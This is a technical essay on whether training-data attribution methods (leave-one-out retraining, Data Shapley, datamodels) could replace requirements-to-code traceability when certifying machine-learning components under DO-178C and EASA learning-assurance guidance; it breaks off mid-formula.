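# Training-data attribution as a substitute for design-to-code traceability

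## Requirements-to-code traceability and why a trained network breaks it

In software engineering, traceability is the practice of recording which requirement each part of a program implements. In civil aviation, a company seeking approval for flight software must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Neural networks fit this scheme badly because a learning algorithm sets their behaviour from example data, and no engineer writes it line by line. Training-data attribution methods estimate which examples produced a given behaviour, so they are a candidate for replacing the missing links. Whether they can do so depends on what the links are for and what exactly a network lacks.

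### DO-178C and its chain of requirements

The central document for aircraft software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it jointly, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Holloway and Graydon (2018), dates the series from 1982. Version B, of December 1992, was a complete rewrite. Version C, finished in November 2011, only updates B, so the present scheme is over thirty years old.

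The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness regulations and allows for others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) does the same, provided that the alternative ensures an equivalent level of software safety. The rules could therefore allow a substitute for trace links, but its sponsor would have to show that it ensures equivalent safety.

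The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no safety effect). The level comes from a separate safety assessment of the whole system. More dangerous levels have more objectives, and Level E has none. At Level D, the developer must trace the software's main requirements to those of the system. At Level C, the developer must also add a more detailed layer of requirements and check the code against it. Level B adds independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the author of an item verifies it, and Level A requires this for more objectives.

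System requirements are at the top of the chain and describe what the aircraft system must do. High-level requirements describe what the software must do to satisfy them. Low-level requirements are detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information. The source code and the tests come next. A trace link is a recorded connection between two such items, and traceability is bidirectional when an engineer can follow the links both ways. The developer hands over the whole set of links as "Trace Data", one of the numbered items of evidence in DO-178C. Trace Data also links requirements to test cases, and test cases to their procedures and results.

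An invented landing-gear warning shows the idea on a small scale:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear not locked. | H1: Switch the warning on when height is under 500 feet and the gear is unlocked in 20 consecutive samples. | L1: At each sample, add 1 to a counter if height is under 500 feet and the gear is unlocked; otherwise reset it to 0. | Line 40: `if (height < 500 && !locked) n = n + 1; else n = 0;` | T1: Gear unlocked at 450 feet for 5 samples, then locked. The counter reaches 5, then returns to 0. |
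| none | none | L2 (derived): Never let the counter exceed 20. | Line 41: `if (n > 20) n = 20;` | T2: Gear unlocked at 450 feet for 1,000 samples. The counter stays at 20. |
| S1 | H1 | L3: Switch the warning on if the counter is 20, otherwise off. | Line 42: `warning = (n >= 20);` | T3: Gear unlocked at 450 feet. The warning is off after 19 samples and on after 20. |

NASA's Software Engineering Handbook recommends a table of this kind because a single exercise produces both the forward trace, read left to right, and the backward trace, read right to left. L2 has no parent because the programmer added it to keep the counter from outgrowing the memory reserved for it. It is a derived requirement, meaning that it arises during development and does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. DO-178C allows derived requirements, but developers must report them to the people who assess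 the system's safety.

### What the links are for

Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument and found that the standard seldom gives reasons for its objectives. So the purposes of traceability, five of which matter here, have to come largely from handbooks and engineers who work with the links.

1. The links show that the code implements every requirement. An empty cell in the code column means a missing or incomplete function, as NASA points out.

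2. They expose code that has no requirement behind it. Suppose a line 43, `if (maintenance) warning = 0;`, survived from bench testing. Nothing stands to its left in the table. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that such extraneous code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. Holloway and Graydon's analysis explains why this strictness makes sense. DO-178C infers that software is safe from the fact that it is correct, and the inference holds only if the requirements contain everything that safety needs and the safety assessors have seen the derived ones. Nobody has assessed line 43.

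3. They tie tests to requirements. If T3 fails, an engineer can go back to L3 and H1 and ask whether the code is wrong or the requirement was unclear. The links also support a check on the tests themselves. Developers run all the tests that they wrote from requirements and look for code that never executed. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that such leftovers can indicate unintended functions, or faults in the requirements or tests.

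4. They find what a change affects. If 500 feet in S1 becomes 700, the links lead through H1 and L1 to line 40 and its test. They also lead to T3, which would still pass at 450 feet and so needs a new case between 500 and 700. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises developers to include the items that a change affects as well as those that they modify.

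5. They let an independent reviewer follow the reasoning. Someone who did not write the program can start at line 42 and arrive at S1 without asking the programmer. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, consider this the reason why conventional software needs no separate methods of explanation: requirements and trace links together already account for each line.

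The first two require a complete set of links, so one missing link is enough to fail either of them. A partial set can still help an engineer who is investigating a change or a failed test.

### How training sets the parameters

Machine learning uses example data to build a model that turns inputs into outputs. A neural network is one such model. It is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that multiply and shift the input. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through the realistic case of a hypothetical component that finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis.

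Dmitriev and colleagues derive the network's requirements from the system's in the usual way. The system-level requirement that the component recognise a sign less than 75 metres away becomes a requirement that the network recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. In a conventional project, low-level requirements and hand-written code would come next. Dmitriev and colleagues instead collected images, using a flight simulator to photograph signs at four airports in varied weather and at different times of day. They kept 500 labelled pictures and put 55% into a training set, 15% into a validation set for comparing settings during development, and 30% into a test set.

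Each training example $z_i$ pairs an image with the correct answer. The loss $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ is a number that grows as the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ departs from that answer. For the sign detector it adds up errors in the position and size of the box around the sign, in the network's confidence, and in the type of sign. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training algorithm takes a small batch $B$ of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

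$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent. Dmitriev and colleagues used a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They trained on 275 images in batches of 13, with a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 30 passes through the data. That is about 21 steps per pass, or up to about 630 steps. They then froze the parameters. Only inference, which means running the frozen network on new images, happens on board.

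The formula shows why nobody can match parameters to requirements one by one. Each step can change every parameter, so each final value is the starting value plus hundreds of small corrections from many images. The trained network then uses the same parameters to process every image. No weight in the sign detector holds the figures 10 and 30. Any ability to recognise signs of that height is spread across weights that also help the network tell red signs from yellow ones. In the landing-gear program, by contrast, a reader can see the one job that line 42 does.

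### How certification engineers describe the gap

The program code that runs a network is short and ordinary, and a developer could trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply these two matrices". But much the same code would run a network trained for a different task, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a complete trace about how this network handles airport signs. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, where they call the parameters at least as important as the code. Flight software already uses numerical parameters, but *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) contrasts a network's parameters with those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities such as position from noisy sensors. Engineers derive the filter's parameters from physics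 or from requirements.

DO-178C has a category for files of numbers that change what a program does, such as configuration tables. In their 2022 paper, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered treating a network's parameters as such a file and rejected the idea. The standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a small table and, in their judgement, impossible for a large network. They wrote that tracing the parameters to functions is "assumed to be practically impossible". That wording is fair, because the claim rests on the experience that people cannot read a network's weights, and nobody has proved that they never will. They also argue that Level D software avoids the problem, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that level.

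Vidot and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse say more bluntly that developers cannot establish the relationship between requirements and learned parameters, and so cannot use traceability to demonstrate that the implementation is complete. They also point out that no one can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, through every imperfect sensor. Developers instead supply a very large number of images and hope the data will fill in what the written requirements leave out. This is arguably the deeper problem, because a trace link needs an item at each end and part of the requirement exists only as images.

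Engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace wrote the most recent industry statement, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), for the European Rotorcraft Forum. They write that weights are "not human-interpretable" and that this limits direct trace links between requirements and implementation. This is a milder claim than that of Vidot and colleagues, but the paper offers no method for recovering the links. They add that the usual check on tests also fails, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, and the search for code that never executed finds nothing.

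Regulators still demand traceability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence calls for applicants to show that a system's decisions are traceable to requirements, while EASA's guidance extends traceability to the data and the training process. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International described the shortcomings of existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and has since been drafting a new one, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first edition in mid-2026, covering only Levels C and D because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. By June 2026, according to Zietsman, the target was December. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, still describes a mismatch between data-driven development and the document-based process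 of DO-178C, and cites a systematic review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality.

Gariel and colleagues list everything that determines what a deterministic network does: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the current input. Of these, the training data contains most of what the developers wanted the network to learn, and a person can inspect its items individually. If the data shaped the parameters, an engineer may be able to trace a behaviour back to the examples behind it. The engineer could then trace those examples to a requirement, provided that someone has linked requirements to data, as Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues did in *Runway Sign Classifier* by tagging image files.

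## What learning-assurance guidance already requires of training data

European guidance already asks developers to connect requirements to training data, which would be one half of a substitute for traceability. The main text is Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human, and Level 2 covers systems that cooperate with a human and may act automatically under human oversight. These AI levels are unrelated to software Levels A to E. The paper sets objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and suggests "anticipated" means of compliance, which are ways for the applicant to show that it has met an objective. EASA may still change these means.

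### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as everything developers do to gain enough confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. It serves the same purpose for trained components as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

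Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from system requirements to detailed design and code, and the right arm comes back up through tests of each layer. EASA's drawing has two Vs side by side, because a machine-learning component exists in two forms. Developers first train a model on their own computers. They then convert it into the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft, and they have to verify both. The steps are roughly these:

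1. Write the requirements for the component and its data.
2. Collect, label, prepare and divide the data.
3. Choose the network's architecture, loss function and training settings.
4. Train the model and compare versions on the validation set.
5. Verify the trained model on the test set.
6. Convert the model for the aircraft's hardware.
7. Verify the inference model, again on the test set, and connect it to the sensors and the rest of the system.
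8. Confirm that the data and the verification work were complete.

Above the dotted line in EASA's drawing, where the work concerns the whole system, developers use conventional methods. Below it, they need methods designed for learning from data. They also often go back and repeat steps. If the test set exposes a weakness, they may add images and retrain the model, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set because they have adjusted the model in response to its results. They may then need to collect a new test set.

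### From operating conditions to data requirements

Suppose a company builds the airport-sign detector of Dmitriev and colleagues under EASA's guidance. A camera on a test aircraft photographs a red sign in fog at dusk, and the company stores the photograph as image 212. The sign is 20 pixels high in the image.

Before that flight, the company has to write down the conditions in which the detector should work. Under Objective DA-03, it lists them as operating parameters with ranges, which form the learned component's operational design domain (ODD). Where it can, it traces these parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system. If the aircraft may taxi in fog with 200 metres' visibility, the company might still limit the detector to visibility of at least 300 metres because it performs badly in thicker fog. EASA allows this narrower range and, in exceptional cases, a wider one if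 the additional conditions improve the model. One range can depend on another, so the visibility limit could be stricter at night.

Some ODD parameters have no parent at system level. For example, blur from a vibrating camera matters to a network that reads pixels, but a description of how the aircraft operates may not mention it. A requirement on blur is then a derived requirement, like L2 in the landing-gear program. DA-08 requires the company to show that it passed all derived requirements on to the people who handle the system's design and safety assessment. DA-09 requires it to show that it validated them and determined their effect on the safety assessment. EASA has carried over DO-178C's rule on derived requirements almost unchanged. But the rule covers only what a person wrote down. If most red signs in the training pictures stand in front of dark grass, the network may rely on dark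 grass, and nobody will report that as a derived requirement.

Under DA-04, the company must set data quality requirements (DQRs) for all the data used in training, testing and verification. The DQRs cover the data's relevance to the intended use; format, accuracy and resolution; the labelling process; protection against corruption; completeness and representativeness; and the independence of the data sets from each other. The company must also be able to determine where the data came from and to trace the data "from their origin to their final operation through the whole pipeline of ...".

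For DA-04, EASA starts from ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data, and explains traceability as the ability to determine the origin of the data. In DO-178C, traceability means links between requirements and code. A company could know the origin of every picture without having connected a requirement to anything the network does. The phrase "final operation" more naturally means the last processing step than the detector's operation on the aircraft, which would extend the trace through the model. The pipeline in question consists of operations on data, and the suggested means of compliance fit the narrower reading.

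EASA expects these requirements to be stricter for more critical components, and a low-criticality application might even share some data between its test set and the other two sets. If the data comes from outside, the company may choose a later stage as the "origin", provided it explains how the source was handled up to that point. For example, the company's trace of a contractor's pictures might begin at delivery.

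Another objective, DA-05, covers the processing that the aircraft must repeat in flight, since a network trained on cropped pictures needs cropped pictures there too. Under the final one, DA-07, the company should validate all these requirements, and EASA suggests that subject-matter experts review whether the ODD is correct and complete.

EASA does not prescribe tools for any of this. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center consider traceability from the system's operating conditions to the ODD, and then to the network, an open problem. They propose tables for recording the parameters at each level, and they tried these on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large store of precalculated advice. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. Their framework addresses seven of EASA's objectives. Only one of these, LM-01,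 concerns the model itself, and it requires only a description of the model's architecture.

### One image on its way to the training set

Under DM-01, the company identifies its data sources and collects data that fits the ODD and the DQRs. It planned the flight that produced image 212 because the ODD includes fog at dusk and the collection had few such pictures. If fog is rare, EASA also accepts rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of existing pictures, and synthetic pictures from a simulator.

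A labeller then draws a box around the sign and marks it as red. DM-02-SL, the version of the objective for supervised learning, requires labels to meet the DQRs. Supervised learning trains on examples that come with the correct answer. Unsupervised learning trains without answers, so only the test set needs labels. The company may hire a contractor to label the data, but it must decide what quality the contractor has to achieve.

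Under DM-03 and DM-04, the company should define and document how it prepares the data. It might crop image 212 and then merge each two-by-two block of pixels into one. The sign would shrink from 20 pixels high to 10, the lower limit in the detector's requirement. A sign 16 pixels high in another photograph would shrink to 8, below the limit. EASA therefore wants a mechanism that keeps the data in line with the DQRs after every transformation. DM-05 applies when developers design features by hand, meaning informative quantities calculated from the raw data. Many image networks learn such features during training, so the company can probably skip DM-05.

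Under DM-06, the company divides the data into training, validation and test sets, and image 212 goes into the training set. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two. EASA would also like the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. Dmitriev and colleagues took all their pictures from a flight simulator, so their test set would not meet this preference.

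DM-07 asks for verification of the data throughout. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the examples in each. With four bands of sign height, three kinds of weather, four airports and three times of day, the sign detector would have

$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 144 \text{ cells}.$$

Dmitriev and colleagues' 275 training images would average fewer than two per cell. An empty cell shows a condition nobody has photographed, much as an empty code column in a trace table shows a function nobody has written. But a full cell is weaker evidence than a full code column, because the network may have learned nothing useful from the images in that cell.

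To check representativeness, EASA suggests statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, that compare a parameter's distribution in the data with the distribution expected in service. These tests work for time of day or brightness but not for everything in a picture, and EASA accepts that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The consortium tried methods on tables, images and speech, and found none that could measure even a subset of those factors separately. All the methods needed expert interpretation, and none was sufficient alone.

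Tracing the data's history is easier. The means of compliance numbered DM-07-4 calls for "unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data", including all intermediate data, and adds that the applicant should show each operation to be reproducible. If $s_{212}$ is the original photograph and $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are the cropping, the merging of pixels and an adjustment of brightness, then the prepared picture is

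$$x_{212} = T_3(T_2(T_1(s_{212}))).$$

An auditor can run the three operations again on the original file and compare the result with the stored picture. In this respect the link is stronger than an ordinary trace link, which records an engineer's judgement that a line of code implements a requirement. The company can also follow the link from original files to prepared pictures. If it discovers that a camera had a loose lens for a week, it can find and replace every prepared picture from that week.

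### Where the chain of links stops

The table follows the links from the operating conditions to the trained model. The details of the sign detector are invented.

| From | To | Objective or means of compliance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's operating conditions | ODD range | DA-03 | Taxiing in fog → visibility of 300 metres or more |
| ODD range | Data quality requirement | DA-04 | Visibility of 300 metres or more → enough pictures of fog at each time of day |
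| Data quality requirement | Data set | DM-01, DM-07 | Enough pictures of fog at dusk → a count of them in the training set |
| Original file | Prepared picture | DM-07-4 | Photograph from the test flight → image 212 |
| Whole training set | Whole trained model | CM-01 | Version 5 of the data → version 5 of the detector |
| **One training example** | **Parameters or behaviour** | **None: the chain stops here** | **Image 212 → unknown** |

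Up to the training set, image 212 has a path of its own. Training then combines it with all the others:

$$\theta = A(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n;\, r)$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the labelled examples, and $r$ stands for random choices such as the starting parameters. EASA asks for good records of this calculation. LM-02 covers requirements on the loss function, the training settings and the method for choosing the starting parameters. LM-05 covers the results, including curves showing how the loss fell. LM-07 requires evidence that the training process is reproducible, and CM-01 puts the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control. An engineer can therefore establish which data set produced which model. None of the objectives for learning, verification, configuration management or explainability requires a link from an individual example to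 the model's parameters or behaviour.

Several of them come near it. LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may perform on new data than it did on its training data. EASA gives a classic example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap $G$ between the two error rates satisfies

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

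where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this family of models could label in every possible way. The formula connects training data to behaviour, but only through the number of examples. Image 212 counts as one, whatever it shows. The bound is also weak. With 275 images, a VC dimension of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to about 0.67, so a model that made no errors in training might still be wrong on two thirds of new pictures. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

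LM-11 comes closer to attribution because it calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA names labelling errors and the replacement of data points as possible sources of instability. The company could test for stability by replacing some training images, retraining, and measuring how much the detector changes. A stable algorithm would produce nearly the same detector each time. The objective concerns the size of the change, so the company need not identify which image caused it.

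Tests link requirements to the model's behaviour. Under LM-10, the company tests the trained model against its requirements and confirms that the test cases cover all of them. The company can therefore trace the requirement to detect signs between 10 and 30 pixels high to both training pictures and test results. But if a test fails, the guidance provides no way to trace the failure to particular training pictures. The company can analyse the model's errors on its training data for systematic faults, as EASA suggests under LM-08. This shows where the model errs but doesn't identify which examples caused the errors.

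EASA recognises that its process may not reveal how a network works internally, and it relies on explainability to fill part of that gap. Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output and help to detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. DO-178C partly serves the last of these aims by tracing code back to requirements. EXP-03 leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. EASA's examples include saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected an output, and maximally activating inputs, which are images that produce the strongest response in part of the network. These methods show what a trained network responds to, but not which training examples made it respond that way. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects new techniques to emerge, so an applicant could propose training-data attribution under EXP-03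 without a change to the objective.

The gap is clearest in accident investigation. EXP-09 requires a recording from which investigators can reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs, and CM-01 requires the company to archive the training data. After an incident on a taxiway, investigators would have the picture the detector misread and all 275 pictures it learned from, but no required record of how the two are connected.

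If a company buys a ready-made model, such as a trained detector, EASA applies the data-management objectives only to the new test set. The company must analyse the model's functions and deactivate those it does not use, but it need not obtain the original training data. Without that data, neither the company nor a regulator could trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it.

### What later documents add

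EASA bases its rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness, RMT.0742, on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper. The task's first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, with three months for comments. A later part of the task is to adapt the general framework to particular aviation domains. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving in that direction.

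On 3 June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where a human may be remote or absent during operation. Comments closed on 12 August, but EASA's consultation page still calls the document a proposed issue, so Issue 02 remains the latest final version. EASA's public descriptions of the NPA and of Proposed Issue 03 cover scope and purpose but do not mention data traceability.

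EASA (2026) presented *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026. The agency wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", which is the premise of attribution. Its suggested questions for applicants are about how the company selected, labelled and protected whole data sets, and whether those data sets are representative. The paper does not mention traceability, but this is weak evidence of a change in policy because the paper is a four-page overview.

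The industry standard is also unfinished. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE International, follows a W-shaped process like EASA's. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running networks, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) described the process that would form its core and found that only three of the existing standards and guidelines they compared covered more than half of its planned objectives. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked use cases are scheduled for mid-2027.

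The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), say that the detailed design produced by training is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The slides describe Draft 7 and list safeguards that work around this problem. The draft covers only Levels C and D and excludes any learning in service. It also sets requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, with more demanding objectives where a failure would have worse effects.

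### Data lineage and attribution

The guidance requires data lineage, a record of where each data item came from and what the developers did to it before training. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each example contributed to a chosen behaviour of the trained model. Suppose the sign detector mistakes a red sign in fog for a yellow one. The lineage records can list every foggy picture in the training set, with its camera, labeller and processing steps, but they cannot show which of these pictures, if any, caused the mistake. An attribution method might rank image 212 as the largest contributor. The engineer would then look at that image, find that someone had labelled its red sign as yellow, and check the lineage records for other images the same labeller had handled.

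An engineer can check whether a lineage link is right by repeating the processing steps. Using attribution scores requires someone to decide how large a score must be to count as a link, because every training step can change every parameter, so almost any picture may have some effect on almost any output. Attribution also produces far more possible links. Each picture has one history, but attributing the detector's output on each of 150 test pictures to 275 training pictures gives 41,250 scores.

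Checking one of those scores means finding out what the detector would have done without the image. A company could remove image 212 from the archived training set, train again with the same settings, and compare the two detectors. The records that EASA already requires would help it do this.

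## Attribution defined by retraining without part of the data

A training example's attribution score is a prediction of what would change if the model were retrained without that example. For instance, image 212's score for the sign detector's mistake in fog is a prediction of how retraining without image 212 would affect that mistake.

### Weights on the training examples

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes an example. The sign detector's training step becomes

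$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} w_i \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_t)$$

so an image with weight 0 never moves the parameters. The whole training procedure $A$ turns a list of weights $w = (w_1, \ldots, w_n)$ into a set of parameters. The query $\phi$ then turns the parameters into one number:

$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)).$$

For the mistake in fog, the query could be the detector's loss on the foggy test picture. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, allow any differentiable function of the parameters, such as the total loss on a test set. Their method requires this because it uses gradients, but the definition by retraining works with any numerical query. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used the margin for image classifiers, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong one.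 They chose the margin because recording only right or wrong answers would have hidden how confident the network was.

The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is the change in the query when its weight goes from 1 to 0:

$$\Delta_i = f(1, \ldots, 1, \underset{i}{0}, 1, \ldots, 1) - f(1, \ldots, 1).$$

For a group of examples, all their weights go to 0 at once.

These effects depend on the training procedure, the query and the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, warn that an example with no value in one context can be very valuable in another. The effect of image 212 may change whenever the company adds or deletes other images, whereas the landing-gear program's link between L1 and line 40 still holds after a change to line 42.

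### A fit to three points

Linear regression is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the model $y = \theta x$, which has one parameter, and fit it to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6). The loss of each point is the squared error $(\theta x_i - y_i)^2$. Setting the derivative of the weighted total to zero gives

$$\theta(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i x_i^2} = \frac{w_1 + 4w_2 + 18w_3}{w_1 + 4w_2 + 9w_3}.$$

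Let the query be $\theta$ itself, which is also the model's prediction at $x = 1$.

| Points left out | Fit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23/14 ≈ 1.643 | |
| (1,1) | 22/13 ≈ 1.692 | +0.049 |
| (2,2) | 19/10 = 1.900 | +0.257 |
| (3,6) | 5/5 = 1.000 | −0.643 |
| (1,1) and (2,2) | 18/9 = 2.000 | +0.357 |

The point (3,6) has the largest effect because it is the only point off the line $y = x$. Leaving out each of the other two points separately raises the slope by 0.049 and 0.257, which add up to 0.306, but leaving out both raises it by 0.357. The totals differ because a point's effect depends on which others are present. Leaving out (1,1) raises the slope by 0.049 when both other points are present, by 0.1 when (2,2) has been removed, and by nothing when (3,6) has been removed.

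### Redundant examples

Duplicate examples make the discrepancy much worse. Suppose the data contains (3,6) ten times. The fit is then 185/95 ≈ 1.947, and leaving out one copy lowers it by only 0.0055. Ten such effects add up to 0.055, but leaving out all ten copies together lowers the fit to 1.000, a drop of 0.947, or about seventeen times that sum. An engineer who looked only at leave-one-out effects would conclude that none of the copies matters.

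The error goes the other way when developers add data. Starting from (1,1) and (2,2), adding one copy of (3,6) raises the fit by 0.643, and adding two copies raises it by 0.783, much less than twice as much. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this double-counting. Their analysis also suggests that similar examples are redundant when they have the same label but complement each other when their labels differ. For example, two red signs in the same fog would largely duplicate each other, but the network would learn more from a red sign and a yellow one as a pair.

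Redundancy is awkward for aviation because EASA's guidance encourages it, by accepting altered copies of images and by favouring stable training under LM-11. The more altered copies a company uses and the more stable its training is, the closer its model's leave-one-out effects come to zero.

Removing whole groups avoids the problem if the company knows which groups to try. A set of 275 images forms 37,675 pairs and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ groups of ten. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes the search for the most influential group of a given size as intractable in general. Data lineage can narrow the search. If ten prepared pictures come from one photograph, or from one careless labeller, the company can remove all ten and retrain.

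### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's method, Data Shapley, averages an example's effect over data sets of every size. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the players are the $n$ examples in the training set $D$, and $V(S)$ is the score of a model trained on the subset $S$. The score is usually overall performance, but it can also be a single query. The value of example $i$ is

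$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The numerator is the marginal contribution of example $i$, the change in the score when it is added to the set $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the contribution within each size and then across all sizes. Equivalently, one can add the examples one at a time in some order, record the change in the score when example $i$ is added, and average that change over all possible orders.

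For the three points, with a slope of 0 when there is no data, the Shapley values are 0.300, 0.196 and 1.146, which add up to the full fit of 1.643. The values of (1,1) and (2,2) are positive because either point raises the slope from 0 to 1 if it is added first. Yet leaving either one out of the full set also raises the slope, so by that measure both points lowered it. Two reasonable definitions therefore disagree about whether (1,1) raised or lowered the slope.

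Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value on grounds of fairness. An example that never changes the score should get a value of zero, and two examples that always contribute equally should get equal values. If the score is a sum of several scores, an example's value should be the sum of its values for each. Shapley's original theory also requires the values to add up to the whole score, and only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) links the method's popularity to this uniqueness. Fairness is a good criterion for paying patients for their medical data, one of Ghorbani and Zou's examples. But a certification engineer mostly wants to know what would happen if the company removed or corrected certain images, and leave-one-out and group effects measure that more directly.

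The exact formula requires a model for every subset, or about $6 \times 10^{82}$ models for 275 images. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders. Each order takes up to 275 trainings, so a thousand orders take up to 275,000. They skip some of these trainings by ending an order once the score is within noise of the full-set score and counting the remaining images' contributions as zero.

Valuing whole sources of data, as Ghorbani and Zou did for 22 British health centres, takes much less computation than valuing individual examples. Computing exact values for the four airports in Dmitriev and colleagues' data would require training only 15 models, one for each combination of airports.

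### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues treat attribution as a regression problem. They train models on many random subsets of the data, each containing the same share $\alpha$ of the examples, and record the query for each model. They then fit a linear formula, the datamodel, that predicts the query from which examples were present:

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j) \right)^2 + \gamma \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

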